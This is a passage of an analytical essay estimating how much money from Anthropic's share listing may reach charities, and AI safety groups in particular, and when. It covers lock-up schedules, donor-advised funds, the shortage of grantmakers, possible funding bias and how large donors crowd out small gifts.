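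Most charities also can't spend the money until someone buys the shares. The block is about 1.6 billion shares, compared with the 980 million that Anthropic and its founders sold in the largest stock-market listing in history. Including the founders' promise, the total is about three times the size of that sale. Selling all of it within a year or two would probably push the price down, so the holders would receive less than today's price suggests. Selling more slowly could avoid most of that loss, but the money would then take many years to arrive.

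The other number is Nan Ransohoff's $37 billion a year, which assumes donors pay out a tenth of her $370 billion pool each year. The Associated Press described this as intended philanthropy and called the calculation "napkin math". US law requires private foundations to pay out only about 5% of their assets a year, which would be $18.5 billion from this pool. Donor-advised funds have no minimum payout, so the yearly sum could be much lower.

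Ransohoff's estimate also counts the money the founders promised as if they had already given it. But it would start from a larger pool if it used current prices and included the fund Anthropic has since announced. The two figures can't be used to check each other because they cover different donors. TechCrunch counts Anthropic's fund but not the founders, while Ransohoff counts the founders and the OpenAI Foundation.

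### Will the donors follow through?

Earlier technology fortunes give little reason for confidence that donors will keep their pledges. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Many have given a lot in absolute terms, but slowly. In November 2026 Fortune reported that Jeff Bezos had donated $199 million of Amazon stock, including shares he had held since 1994. It also reported that most of the 2025 giving by Elon Musk's $16 billion foundation went to another Musk nonprofit.

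Moskovitz and Tuna already pay for much of the work on AI safety, and their organisation has directed more than $8 billion since 2014. That averages only about $670 million a year, even though they had professional staff and had decided early on to give away most of their fortune. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, said that turning philanthropic capital into grants is hard and "not an automatic step".

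A donor can also fail to deliver on a pledge by losing their wealth. Sam Bankman-Fried was one of the main backers of effective altruism until his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022, and he is now serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. Comparing Anthropic to a fraud would be unfair, since it has real revenue and audited accounts, but its share price has already ranged from about $74 to over $106 in less than two weeks of trading. A pledge of shares is worth less to charities if the price falls.

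Some critics question Anthropic's motives. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a longtime critic of the AI industry, said the company was "playing games" when it announced the fund. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but said he would not get too excited until he saw evidence of what was happening. Buchanan's position is more useful because he said what would change his mind. The August gifts are the first such evidence, and they are irrevocable, though small compared with the pledges.

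There are several reasons to think this group will do better than earlier ones. Founders often keep their shares because selling them means losing control of the company. Anthropic's founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and World Journal reports that a founder keeps a say in how those votes are cast as long as they retain 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing. The founders could therefore give away 98% of those shares without losing control.

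These founders also know more about giving than most newly rich people. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy. Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic founder, has recalled that when he and Dario Amodei were doctoral students, they discussed which charitable causes could do the most good. This background does not oblige them to give, but they can start without first learning how grantmaking works.

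Soskis expects more urgency from AI donors because they believe the technology brings both extreme danger and great promise. Adam Nash, the chief executive of Daffy, also expects younger donors to give faster, but his company makes its money from donor-advised funds, so he has an interest in saying so. Even a donor who thinks AI will soon change everything might keep her shares because she expects them to rise.

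Anthropic employees who kept their shares instead of selling them in the tender offer saw them more than triple in value by the listing. That probably makes some of them less willing to part with shares now. Old pledges have also become more expensive to keep. An employee who pledged 10,000 shares when they were worth $56,000 must now give up about $1 million.

The staff's pledges and the match look like the most dependable part of the Anthropic money. The founders' promise is the least dependable, and a cautious donor might leave it out when estimating what will arrive in the next few years. At the listing price, the staff's pledges and the match come to about $66 billion. If staff kept only half their pledges and the match shrank in proportion, about $33 billion would remain. Doubling AI safety funding in 2027 would take about 6% of that.

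## When could the money be spent?

A share that an Anthropic employee has pledged goes through five steps before it pays anyone's salary at an AI safety group. First, Anthropic has to let her sell the share or give it away, which is the only step with a published timetable. Then she, or the donor-advised fund (DAF) that receives the share, has to find a buyer. She has to choose a group to support, a grantmaker usually evaluates the group, and the money then has to reach it.

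### Sales before the listing

While Anthropic was private, it treated any share transfer its board had not approved as void, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). It also barred special-purpose vehicles, companies that pool investors' money to hold a single asset, from buying its stock.

In 2025 Anthropic bought back some of its own shares. Current and former staff with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their holdings, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The price valued the company at $61.5 billion, and Anthropic expected to spend several hundred million dollars.

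The tender offer that opened in February 2026 was much larger. A donation adviser wrote on LessWrong, partly from private information, that staff sold about $5 billion of shares, up to $10 million each before tax. Staff also asked their DAFs to sell shares, but Anthropic or the DAF provider (the adviser did not know which) capped those sales at $250 million. The adviser thought the funds would otherwise have sold more.

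If that account is right, the rules did more than the staff to hold back charitable money. The $250 million equals about 14% of what Manifund expects AI safety funders to give in 2026, though it could have gone to any cause. Selling early was also expensive, because the shares the funds sold at $25.91 each would have been worth about $1 billion at the 30 November closing price.

### The lock-up timetable

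The largest single release of shares from Anthropic's lock-up would come at most 180 days after pricing, a figure people often give as the length of the whole lock-up. The company priced its shares and received clearance from the regulator on 18 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The 180th day after that is 17 May 2027, and the release would take effect after trading closes, so those holders could first sell on the exchange on 18 May. The release comes earlier if Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results sooner.

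The table combines the final figures in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) with the later dates that Financial Express took from the prospectus. Financial Express used share counts from before Anthropic enlarged the offering, but the rows still add up to MarketWatch's total of 15.5 billion restricted shares. All the amounts are maximums and include outside investors' shares.

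| Date | Shares released (billion) | Running total (billion) | Part of all restricted shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2% |
| 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February | 1.3 | 1.6 | 10% |
| Two trading days after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 | 3.3 | 21% |
| Five dates in the following ten weeks | 2.4 | 5.7 | 37% |
| After first-quarter results, or 17 May 2027 if earlier | 3.0 | 8.7 | 56% |
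| Four dates in the following eleven weeks | 1.8 | 10.5 | 68% |
| Six dates after second-quarter results | 3.1 | 13.6 | 88% |
| After third-quarter results, or 18 November 2027 if earlier | 1.9 | 15.5 | 100% |

Staff have their own rules within this schedule. They could sell 10% of their shares on the day of the listing and can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its first results as a public company in early 2027, Mint reported. After that, most of them will need a 10b5-1 plan, a written agreement that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale in advance. They can set up a plan only in a five-day window around quarterly results, and many must then wait 60 days before the first sale. An employee who sets one up in early May could start selling in early July.

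Many staff cannot give away most of their shares before spring 2027, because the date the Associated Press gave in its story on KSL applies to gifts as well as sales. This fits Mint's report that staff can sell only 45% of their shares before then. If staff could give away shares during the lock-up, they could put them into their DAFs at once, even if the funds had to wait to sell.

The lock-up may still delay donations less than it seems. Staff have pledged roughly 242 million shares, under 9% of the about 2.8 billion they held at the listing. Together, they could meet their pledges from the 35% they can sell after the annual results, if Anthropic lets them donate those shares as well as sell them. Some early employees have probably pledged much more than 45% of what they own and would have to wait longer. For everyone else, the lock-up will soon stop being the main cause of delay.

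The founders must wait longer. They can transfer up to 29% of their shares after the first-quarter results or on 17 May, whichever comes first, and the rest after the third-quarter results or on 18 November 2027. The early release covers about 490 million shares, just over a third of what they have promised to give.

The number of shares coming onto the market could reduce what each one raises for charity. Anthropic and the selling shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares, including 147 million under the underwriters' option, according to Anthropic (2026). That is less than a tenth of the number still to be released. The price fell from $111.50 at the opening on 19 November to $88.30 at the close the next day, then recovered to $106.45 by 30 November. Michael Kramer, the fund manager who wrote the MarketWatch article, expects the extra supply to hold down the price. Since the release dates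 are public, buyers may already have allowed for some of that supply.

OpenAI had filed its own draft registration papers by the summer of 2026, but it was still private when Anthropic listed. If it lists in the first half of 2027 and uses a lock-up similar to Anthropic's, its staff will be free to sell most of their shares in late 2027 or 2028. The OpenAI Foundation can make grants before a listing, and it planned to begin this year.

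### How good the forecasts were

Kaufman took a June 2027 listing date from Manifold, a prediction market. Adding a 180-day lock-up gives December 2027. The largest release of shares will come by mid-May 2027, so a donor who planned around December would have overestimated the time left by about seven months. An error of that size is unsurprising for a median forecast, which should turn out too late about half the time.

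Forecasts improved after the tender offer. In March 2026 traders on Kalshi, another prediction market, put the chance of a listing in 2026 at 67%, and in April traders on Manifold put the chance of one within a year at about 75%. An Anthropic employee objected at the time that a company can prepare for a listing and never go through with it, and advised people not to make career decisions that depended on one. The listing did happen, but the advice was still good.

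The same forecasters were less accurate about the lock-up. The LessWrong adviser expected that staff could sell only a tiny amount for the first six months, and the adviser who wrote in the summer expected that they could sell nothing for 180 days. Staff could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day. By August, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* had reported that Anthropic was considering longer lock-ups than usual, and the founders did get longer ones. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, 24 days before trading began, so donors had little time to replace their guesses with facts.

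The most important forecast for small donors is still unresolved. In March the LessWrong adviser expected Anthropic's staff to start giving on at least the scale of Coefficient Giving three to nine months after a listing, which means between 19 February and 19 August 2027. The release of shares after the annual results makes the February date possible. The estimate covers only when large-scale giving would start among people whose main concern is the long-term future, and the adviser described the accompanying figures for ownership and giving as quick guesses.

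### From the fund to a decision

Once an employee has put shares in a DAF, she has no deadline for granting the money to charities. American DAFs as a group pay out somewhat more than 20% of their assets a year, but many accounts pay out nothing in a given year.

Even the average rate is slow for a field whose members expect its most important years to come soon. An account that pays out 20% of its balance each year, and earns nothing on the rest, takes just over three years to give away half its money. If the shares in the account rise by 25% a year, the balance never falls.

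Tax will probably widen the gap between giving and spending. Employees who sell a lot of shares in 2027 will have very large taxable incomes that year, and giving to a donor-advised fund (DAF) by 31 December reduces their tax. DAFs may therefore receive a lot of money in late 2027 without a matching rise in grants.

Donors also need time to choose. Employees at the leading AI companies told one adviser that they each receive up to 20 unsolicited emails a week from charities and wealth managers. The adviser has an interest here, because he runs a philanthropic advisory business and recommends going through advisers. Still, people with demanding jobs and that many emails may well put off the decision. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that his relationships with philanthropic advisers may matter more than his contacts with employees.

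### The shortage of grantmakers

An employee who wants to fund AI safety can give to a group she already knows, but most donors with millions to give will want someone to check the options. A Coefficient Giving employee estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants, and others have repeated that estimate. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving had three grant investigators on its technical AI safety team, and Longview had six AI grantmakers.

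A shortage of staff seems to have limited the technical team's grants. The team gave $40 million in 2024 and more than $140 million in 2025, while tripling its headcount, and its own staff judged that the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If good projects had been running out, the extra grants should have looked worse. But nobody outside has checked the staff's judgment. A former employee also recalled seeing plausible proposals rejected, or left waiting too long, because nobody had time to evaluate them.

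Three investigators handled $140 million in a year, or about $47 million each. At that rate, doubling the field's expected giving for 2026 would take about 40 more grantmakers, roughly as many as the whole field had. Training them could take a year or more, because a grantmaker has to know the research and the people who do it.

The calculation probably exaggerates the problem. A $70 million grant to a well-known laboratory does not take ten times as much work to evaluate as a $7 million one, so large funders can make larger grants. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments in August 2026 alone were two and a half times what its technical team gave in all of 2025. The shortage will mostly slow money for new or little-known groups, which someone has to evaluate from scratch.

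### Ways to bring the money forward

An employee who wants to give before she can sell her shares probably can't borrow against them. The LessWrong adviser wrote that Anthropic's contracts with employees and investors forbade this, OpenAI reportedly forbids it too, and lock-up agreements usually do as well. Borrowing becomes easier once the shares trade freely, but by then she could give the shares away.

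Manifund (2025) proposed what it called an equity swap as a way around the rules. In its example, Alice works at Anthropic and wants to give $100,000 to MATS, a research training programme. She donates $25,000 of shares to Manifund, and Anthropic's match brings the total to $100,000. Dave, a donor with cash, gives Manifund $100,000. The two then swap, so Alice can send cash to MATS immediately and Dave can direct the shares. If the shares are worth five times as much when Anthropic goes public, Dave can direct $500,000 to a charity of his choice.

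The idea was not adopted. In April 2025 Manifund noted that Anthropic was not very interested and was arranging its DAFs differently. Dave's $100,000 would have become about $1.9 million, since the share price has risen about nineteenfold from the $5.61 that Protos gives for March 2025.

A swap brings money forward only if the person with cash would otherwise have held on to it. If Dave was going to donate his $100,000 in 2025 anyway, working charities receive the same total that year, and the swap only lets Alice choose the charities instead of him. The same condition applies to an informal version, in which a donor lets an employee direct her gifts now in return for directing some of his later. That version also relies on trust, because neither could enforce the promise.

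Large funders can give sooner without any contract by spending their reserves faster, as Coefficient Giving is doing. When it raised its commitment to GiveWell in July, it said it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work", and Berger said the organisation might grow partly "because we want to spend faster in response to these trends". Charities can also hire before the money arrives, although groups that did this before the FTX cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022 had reason to regret it.

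### When the first large grants could arrive

The next table follows one pledged share through a fast case and a slow one. The dates for permission come from the lock-up schedule, and the rest are rough guesses. The fast case assumes Anthropic publishes its annual results by mid-February, and Kramer thought they might come in January. The two weeks for evaluation are about how long Coefficient Giving took to approve its grant for Tsimerman's institute.

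| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to sell or give | Mid-February 2027 | November 2027 |
| Transfer to a DAF and sale | 2 weeks | 3 months |
| Donor's choice | Already made | 1 year |
| Evaluation | 2 weeks | 6 months |
| Payment | 2 weeks | 2 months |
| **Money reaches the group** | **End of March 2027** | **October 2029** |

The two cases are two and a half years apart, and more than half of the difference comes from the steps after the lock-up. The first large grants should come from the quickest of thousands of possible donors, while the typical dollar will move much more slowly. Some of these grants may already have been made from the $250 million that the DAFs raised in the tender offer. Outsiders would struggle to tell, because the organisations that run DAFs publish their grants without naming the account behind each one.

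The first grants of $10 million or more from Anthropic staff to AI safety groups will most likely arrive between April and September 2027. Large gifts from the founders are unlikely before the second half of 2027. Most of the money from staff and founders will probably reach working charities in 2028 or later.

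## How much of it would go to AI safety, and to which groups?

The most detailed published estimate, which is one writer's quick guess, is that about a fifth of what Anthropic's staff and founders have promised to charity would go to AI safety. At the listing price, that would be about $38 billion, or 20 times what Manifund expects AI safety funders to give in 2026. Nobody has published a survey of the donors.

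### The published guesses

The highest and lowest guesses from before the listing are at least a hundredfold apart, partly because they measure different things. The lowest came from a forum discussion about whether to give early. Using invented numbers, one commenter supposed that staff who sympathised with effective altruism would own at most $20 billion of shares, three quarters of them would follow through, and they would give away half. This gives $7.5 billion, or about $500 million a year over 20 years with interest.

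Another commenter thought this was far too high, because almost nobody gives away half of what they have. The commenter recalled a survey in which people who take well-paid jobs in order to donate gave a median of about 5% of their income. They expected Anthropic's staff to donate between $250 million and $1 billion in total across all causes.

That guess is already out of date, because the shares that staff donated in August 2026, together with the company's match, were worth at least $3.1 billion at the listing price. The 5% figure describes people who give from a salary, and few of them have an employer that adds three dollars for each dollar they give. A third commenter in the same discussion had pointed this out and expected much more than $1 billion.

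An estimate from early 2025, when Anthropic was about to be valued at $60 billion, was also too low. It assumed that a fifth of employees would donate a fifth of their shares within four years, or $90 million a year before matching. One participant called that very optimistic. Another offered an even-odds bet that the total before matching would pass $400 million within four years. Staff gave more than that in under two years, since the August gifts alone came to at least 9 million shares.

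The high guesses came from LessWrong in 2026. In March, the adviser who wrote about the tender offer guessed that about a tenth of Anthropic would in effect belong to people who give to long-term causes, a category that includes AI safety. That would be $100 billion if the company were worth $1 trillion. The adviser said someone should investigate properly. A mid-year post gave a fuller breakdown, with the caveat in a footnote that readers should not defer to it.

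### One estimate at the listing price

The mid-2026 estimate divides ownership of Anthropic among its founders, staff and outside investors, and includes a guess at how much of each group's holding will pay for good AI safety work. The fourth column below applies those guesses to the $1.5 trillion valuation. The last column replaces the guessed holdings and pledges with figures from the prospectus and the press where available.

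| Holder | Guessed part of Anthropic | Part of that going to good AI safety work | Value at the listing ($ billion) | Value using reported figures ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 10% | 17% | 26 | 24 |
| Staff | 24% | 14% | 50 | 14 |
| Outside investors | 66% | 3.5% | 35 | 35 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **7.4%** | **111** | **73** |

The founders have promised 80% of their shares, so 17% of their shares is about a fifth of the promise. The writer also guessed that staff had pledged 65% of their shares and that 14% of their shares would go to good AI safety work, again about a fifth of the pledge. For investors, the writer supposed that AI safety philanthropists hold 5% of the shares and will spend 70% of that well.

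The guess for the founders was close, since they hold about 9% of the company. The guess for staff was much too high. It implies they had pledged nearly 16% of Anthropic, worth about $234 billion at the listing. The staff's pledges and the company's match come to about $66 billion, and a fifth of that is $14 billion. Staff may also donate shares they never pledged, so the amount from them could turn out larger.

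Outsiders can't check the figure for investors while the size of Moskovitz and Tuna's stake is secret, and not all of that money would be new.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The low and high cases are illustrations, and I have chosen them to be wide.

| Assumption | Value used above | Low case | High case | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of staff and founder gifts going to good AI safety work | 21% | 5% | 50% | 44 to 124 |
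| Part of investors' shares held by AI safety philanthropists | 5% | 1% | 10% | 45 to 107 |
| Part of the founders' promise kept | 100% | 0% | 100% | 49 to 73 |
| Part of the staff's pledges kept | 100% | 50% | 100% | 66 to 73 |

The assumption about which causes donors will choose affects the total for AI safety most, and it has the least evidence behind it. The founders' promise is legally weak, but that affects the total less.

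Staff giving matters more over the next few years than its size suggests, because the founders must wait longer and have no timetable for giving. If all of the staff's pledged shares and the match were already in donor-advised funds (DAFs) that paid out 20% a year, AI safety would get about $2.7 billion in the first year with 21% of the payouts, $660 million with 5%, and $6.6 billion with 50%. The lowest figure is about a third of the field's expected funding for 2026, and the highest is more than three times that funding.

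Existing AI safety groups might not receive all of it. The same LessWrong writer thought that about $7 billion in today's money would be enough to fund AI safety nonprofits until AI surpasses people at nearly everything. The writer would keep most of the rest to buy computing power for safety research once AI systems can do that research. A donor who agreed could set aside her whole fortune for AI safety and still give little to any existing group.

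### What staff have supported so far

Campaign gifts are the best public record of what Anthropic's staff choose to support, because US campaigns report their donors' employers. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from Anthropic employees up to the end of March 2026, totaling more than $880,000. About a third of the money went to two candidates. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember and the main author of the state's RAISE Act, received $186,000. Scott Wiener, the state senator who led the effort to pass California's SB 53, received more than $110,000. Both laws require AI developers to be more open about their safety practices.

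Employees who give to politics therefore seem to care a lot about AI rules. But the average donor gave more than $12,500, so only about 70 people made these gifts, and the three largest donors gave nearly a third of the total. The count also ends soon after the tender offer, when many employees had just received cash for their shares. These gifts are weak evidence of where the other 5,200 or so employees would send money, or which charities any of them would choose.

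OpenAI's staff gave less, a little over $300,000 in 162 donations. Many of the largest donors appeared to work on AI safety.

Links to effective altruism are another clue to where the money might go. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, a tiny part of the staff, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. Two Anthropic founders, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, have signed the Giving What We Can Pledge, a public promise to donate at least 10% of their income to effective charities. The pledge does not favour AI safety, and many effective altruists give to global health instead.

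Early employees will have influence out of proportion to their numbers. If the earlier estimate of staff pledges is right, those on three-to-one terms account for about 616 million of the 792 million shares that staff and the match would provide, or nearly four fifths. One forum commenter expected early staff to be more sympathetic to effective altruism than recent hires. Such sympathy makes gifts to AI safety more likely, but also gifts to malaria programmes and farm animals.

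### The other causes

Most of Anthropic's own giving in 2026 has gone to causes other than AI safety. It pledged $200 million to study AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million to Bay Area charities. The $200 million is for trials and evaluations of public policies, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic pledges $200 million to study AI's economic impact, job losses*. Together, the three pledges are ten times the $40 million Anthropic gave to Public First Action, which advocates for AI safeguards. Canelakes counts that $40 million as policy spending rather than charity.

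The Public Benefit Fund will probably add little money for outside safety groups. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists AI safety research among the work the company keeps in-house, because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit. The fund is for things that do not fit inside the company, such as help for workers. Anthropic could still give some of the money to safety nonprofits, but donors have no reason yet to count on it.

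The founders may have similar priorities, judging by Dario Amodei's January essay and the gift one of them reportedly plans to make to Trump Accounts.

Global health charities are preparing for the money too. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth. Recipients need a mobile phone, so this year it raised money for a supply chain that can deliver many more phones, at about $15 each. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing has influenced many technology donors, called the moment a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity to reduce extreme poverty.

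These charities have an advantage with busy donors, because an employee without time to compare research groups can rely on GiveWell's estimates. Coefficient Giving told Transformer that it had raised more than $300 million from other donors for global health and wellbeing in the past few years. Some donors will no doubt give to Coefficient for AI safety instead, but nothing suggests that wealthy donors choose AI by default.

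Animal welfare groups are seeking donations from the same people. Senterra Funders, which advises donors to animal causes, recommends funds to Anthropic employees, and a forum commenter complained that this felt like lobbying people who were about to become rich. Cameron Meyer Shorb of Wild Animal Initiative expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. The Information suggested that the recipients could be very different from those in earlier waves of philanthropy, because so many AI researchers have ties to effective altruism, which takes an interest in overlooked causes.

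### Groups the money may not reach

Some groups turn down some or all of this money. METR, a nonprofit that tests what new AI models can do, told Transformer that it does not take money from AI companies, their executives, or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It said it usually applies tighter limits and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses gifts from leading AI companies and their employees.

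Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had not published a policy on gifts from these companies' staff.

Anthropic's rules may discourage some groups from accepting donations from its employees. Since February, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, has required that outside reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, has pointed out that employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A group that hopes to review Anthropic would have to decide whether to accept donations that could disqualify it.

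A group can easily refuse a cheque written in the donor's own name, but refusing is harder when the money comes from a DAF, whose grants need not name the account holder, or from a grantmaker that pools many people's gifts. If Coefficient Giving takes in a lot of money from Anthropic's staff, METR would have to decide whether a Coefficient grant still counts as independent.

Other groups would accept the money but may not be offered it. MIRI and PauseAI argue that companies should stop developing advanced AI, and people whose wealth comes from Anthropic shares seem unlikely to give either much money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of declining to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", but a funder could also turn the group down because it thinks public protest is ineffective.

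Lobbying groups face a different obstacle because DAF money can't go to 501(c)(4) organisations, and the match makes this obstacle larger. When an employee on the older terms donates one share through the programme, 501(c)(3) charities receive four shares. If she gives that share to a 501(c)(4) instead, the group gets one share and she gets no deduction, so this makes sense only if she thinks the group does more than four times as much good per dollar. On the newer terms, it would need to do more than twice as much.

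Some employees may believe that. One who had pledged half of their shares to 501(c)(3) charities wrote that this might have been a mistake, because political giving could be worth more than the match and the tax advantages combined. Staff still own more than ten times as many shares as they have pledged, so they could fund lobbying generously from the rest. Donors who give shares directly to a 501(c)(4) also avoid the capital gains tax they would owe if they sold the shares first.

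Campaigns can take very little of this money. Transformer gives the limit as $3,500 per person for each election, or $7,000 for a candidate's primary and general election combined. The limit is the same for a founder with $20 billion of shares as for a new hire. If all 5,300 employees gave the maximum to a single candidate, they would raise $37 million, but Bores received the equivalent of about 27 maximum gifts from them. Larger sums have to go to super PACs, which can take unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with the candidates they support. Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, has already set one up to back Bores.

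The shortage of grantmakers may also keep the money from reaching new and little-known groups. One forum writer expected it either to go to the same few organisations as now or to sit in donor-advised funds.

### Would the money favour Anthropic's view of safety?

An early forum discussion, *Possible Anthropic billionaires*, opened with a post saying that donors from one company would probably share many opinions, including a good opinion of Anthropic. The post asked how to keep this from distorting the wider community's judgement.

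A forum essay from March 2026 describes the worry in more detail. Its author thinks groups whose work fits with Anthropic's continued operation, such as those that run tests for its safety policy, will attract gifts, while groups whose work implies that Anthropic should stop will attract few. Over time the first kind would grow and the second would not, even if every donor were sincere and none told a charity what to say. The author compares this to drug companies paying for research on their own products, where dependence on the funder makes it harder to report that a drug does not work.

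A critic on LessWrong predicted that most of the money would go to inoffensive safety research of the kind AI companies already do. The critic first wrote that Anthropic's shareholders think speeding up AI is a good idea. Someone replied that Anthropic has publicly supported having the option to slow or pause AI development. The critic then narrowed the claim, saying that these donors are more optimistic about getting through the arrival of advanced AI without a pause and will therefore prefer technical research. The narrower claim is easier to defend, and it could be true without anyone being dishonest. Whether that preference is a bias depends on whether a pause is the best thing to fund, which the two sides disagree about.

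Those who are less worried answer that thousands of employees will not give as a bloc. Some are probably critical of the company, and some may fund groups that want to stop it. The essay's author conceded that drug company employees donate to critics of the industry all the time, but replied that employees could tilt the field without being unanimous if enough of them agreed. A comment from the employee who had second thoughts about their pledge supports the author. In response to the suggestion that their shares had biased them, they wrote that their donation preferences were so close to those of other staff that their own shares hardly changed their incentives.

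The political donations don't clearly show whether staff would give independently of Anthropic's views. They went to candidates who want to regulate Anthropic, which simple self-interest would not predict. But Anthropic also supports the general approach of those laws and funds Public First, the group that backs both candidates, so staff who agreed with their employer about everything could have made the same gifts. Donations to PauseAI or MIRI would distinguish independent judgment from agreement with Anthropic, but there is no public record of such donations on a large scale.

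Coefficient Giving already supplies more than half of the money for AI safety. In October 2025 it called for more funders who could "correct our blind spots and make new bets". Several hundred new donors could do that even if most of them liked Anthropic, provided they made their own choices. If they hand their money to Coefficient because they are busy, the same people will decide how to spend a larger total.

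The essay predicts that within five years, money from Anthropic shares will exceed 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding, and that groups that have called for binding limits on AI developers will grow more slowly than the rest. If other funders kept giving $1.85 billion a year, Anthropic staff would need to give about $1.2 billion a year to reach 40%, which is less than 2% of their pledges and the matching funds. The second prediction is the real test of bias, because it could prove false even if staff give enormous sums.

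## Would the new money make later small gifts worth less?

If Anthropic's staff come to supply 40% of AI safety groups' income, a small donor to the same groups may achieve less than she would today. Economists call it crowding out when one donor's gift does less good because another donor gives, or would have given, to the same thing. This can happen through diminishing returns, displacement or withdrawal, which donors often talk about as a single effect.

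Diminishing returns set in once the Windfall has paid for a group's best projects, so a later gift pays for something less useful.

Some large donors decide how big a group's budget should be, look at what everyone else is giving, and pay the difference. A dollar from a small donor then displaces a dollar of the large donor's grant. The group's budget stays the same, and the large donor has that dollar to spend elsewhere.

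Withdrawal happens when the field starts to look rich. Donors send their money to other causes, or charities stop asking for it. This reduces the total that small donors give, but it doesn't make the remaining gifts less valuable. They may even do more good, because the charities receiving them have less money from other people. Withdrawal is therefore not a reason to give this year instead of next.

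### Where a $10,000 gift ends up

Suppose an AI safety group expects to spend $3 million next year. A large donor will provide $1.8 million, or 60%, and others will provide the remaining $1.2 million. A small donor then gives an extra $10,000. The effect of that gift depends on how the large donor arrived at $1.8 million.

If the large donor fills gaps, it decides the group should have $3 million in total and gives whatever other people don't. When it sees that others will now give $1.21 million, it cuts its own grant to $1.79 million. The group still gets $3 million, and the large donor has $10,000 left for something else.

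If the large donor pays a fixed share, it gives 60% of the group's total budget. The $1.21 million from other people is now 40% of the budget, so the budget grows to $3.025 million and the large donor's grant to $1.815 million. The group gets $25,000 more, and $15,000 of that comes out of the large donor's other grants.

The large donor might also have promised $1.8 million regardless of what others do. In that case the group simply gets $10,000 more.

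The table compares these outcomes by measuring the good done by the $10,000 gift in units of the large donor's last dollar, which goes to the weakest project the donor is still willing to fund.

| What the large donor does | Extra money for the group | Change in the large donor's other grants | Good done if the group is twice as good as the last grant | Good done if it is equally good | Good done if it is half as good |
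|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fills the gap | $0 | +$10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Gives a set sum | +$10,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Pays a 60% share | +$25,000 | −$15,000 | $35,000 | $10,000 | −$2,500 |

When the large donor fills the gap, the small donor has in effect given her $10,000 to the large donor. Her gift is worth exactly as much as the large donor's last dollar elsewhere, however good her group is. She loses only the difference in value between her group and the large donor's weakest grant, and if her group is worse than that grant, her gift does more good this way.

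A fixed share magnifies the effect of her choice, whether good or bad. If she picks a group half as good as the large donor's last grant, her gift does harm because it pulls $15,000 away from better projects.

All three cases fit one formula. Let V be the good the group does with an extra dollar and M the good done by the large donor's last dollar elsewhere. If the large donor cuts its grant to the group by d dollars for each dollar she gives, then each of her dollars does

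(1 − d) × V + d × M

When the large donor fills gaps, d is 1 and only M is left. When it gives a fixed sum, d is 0. When it pays a 60% share, d is −1.5, because the grant rises by $1.50 for each dollar she gives. Most real cases probably lie between these.

Full displacement can also undo front-loading. Suppose she gives $10,000 in 2026 to do some good before the Windfall arrives. If the large donor cuts its grant by $10,000 and keeps that money until 2028, the field spends no more in 2026 than it would have without her. This could easily happen at a grantmaker short of staff, because its spending depends on how many projects it can evaluate rather than how much money it has.

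Multi-year grants delay this effect. A small gift to Redwood Research next month will not shrink Coefficient Giving's two-year commitment to it. But if Coefficient considers Redwood's savings when it renews the grant, the gift may lower a payment in 2028, when money could be much easier to raise.

It is hard to say how often large donors fill whatever gap small gifts leave in a group's budget. A $10,000 gift is 0.3% of a $3 million budget, and a busy grantmaker will not recalculate a grant for that. But grant applicants usually have to state what other income they expect, and a few hundred small gifts will noticeably change that figure. Large donors are therefore more likely to offset donations a group receives every year than a one-off gift it did not expect.

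Anthropic's staff are unlikely to fill gaps in a group's budget when they give on their own. Few will know the group's target budget, and none will wait to see what small donors give first. Their gifts should cause diminishing returns but very little displacement. If they give through Coefficient Giving or Longview instead, people who do look at whole budgets will control more of the field's money.

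### How people react to big gifts

Most research on crowding out looks at whether private donors give less to a charity after the government gives it a grant. In the oldest theory, donors give a dollar less for every dollar of the grant because they care only about the charity's total funding. But people also give because it feels good or improves their image, as Andreoni (2019) points out in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, so the actual drop in donations should be smaller.

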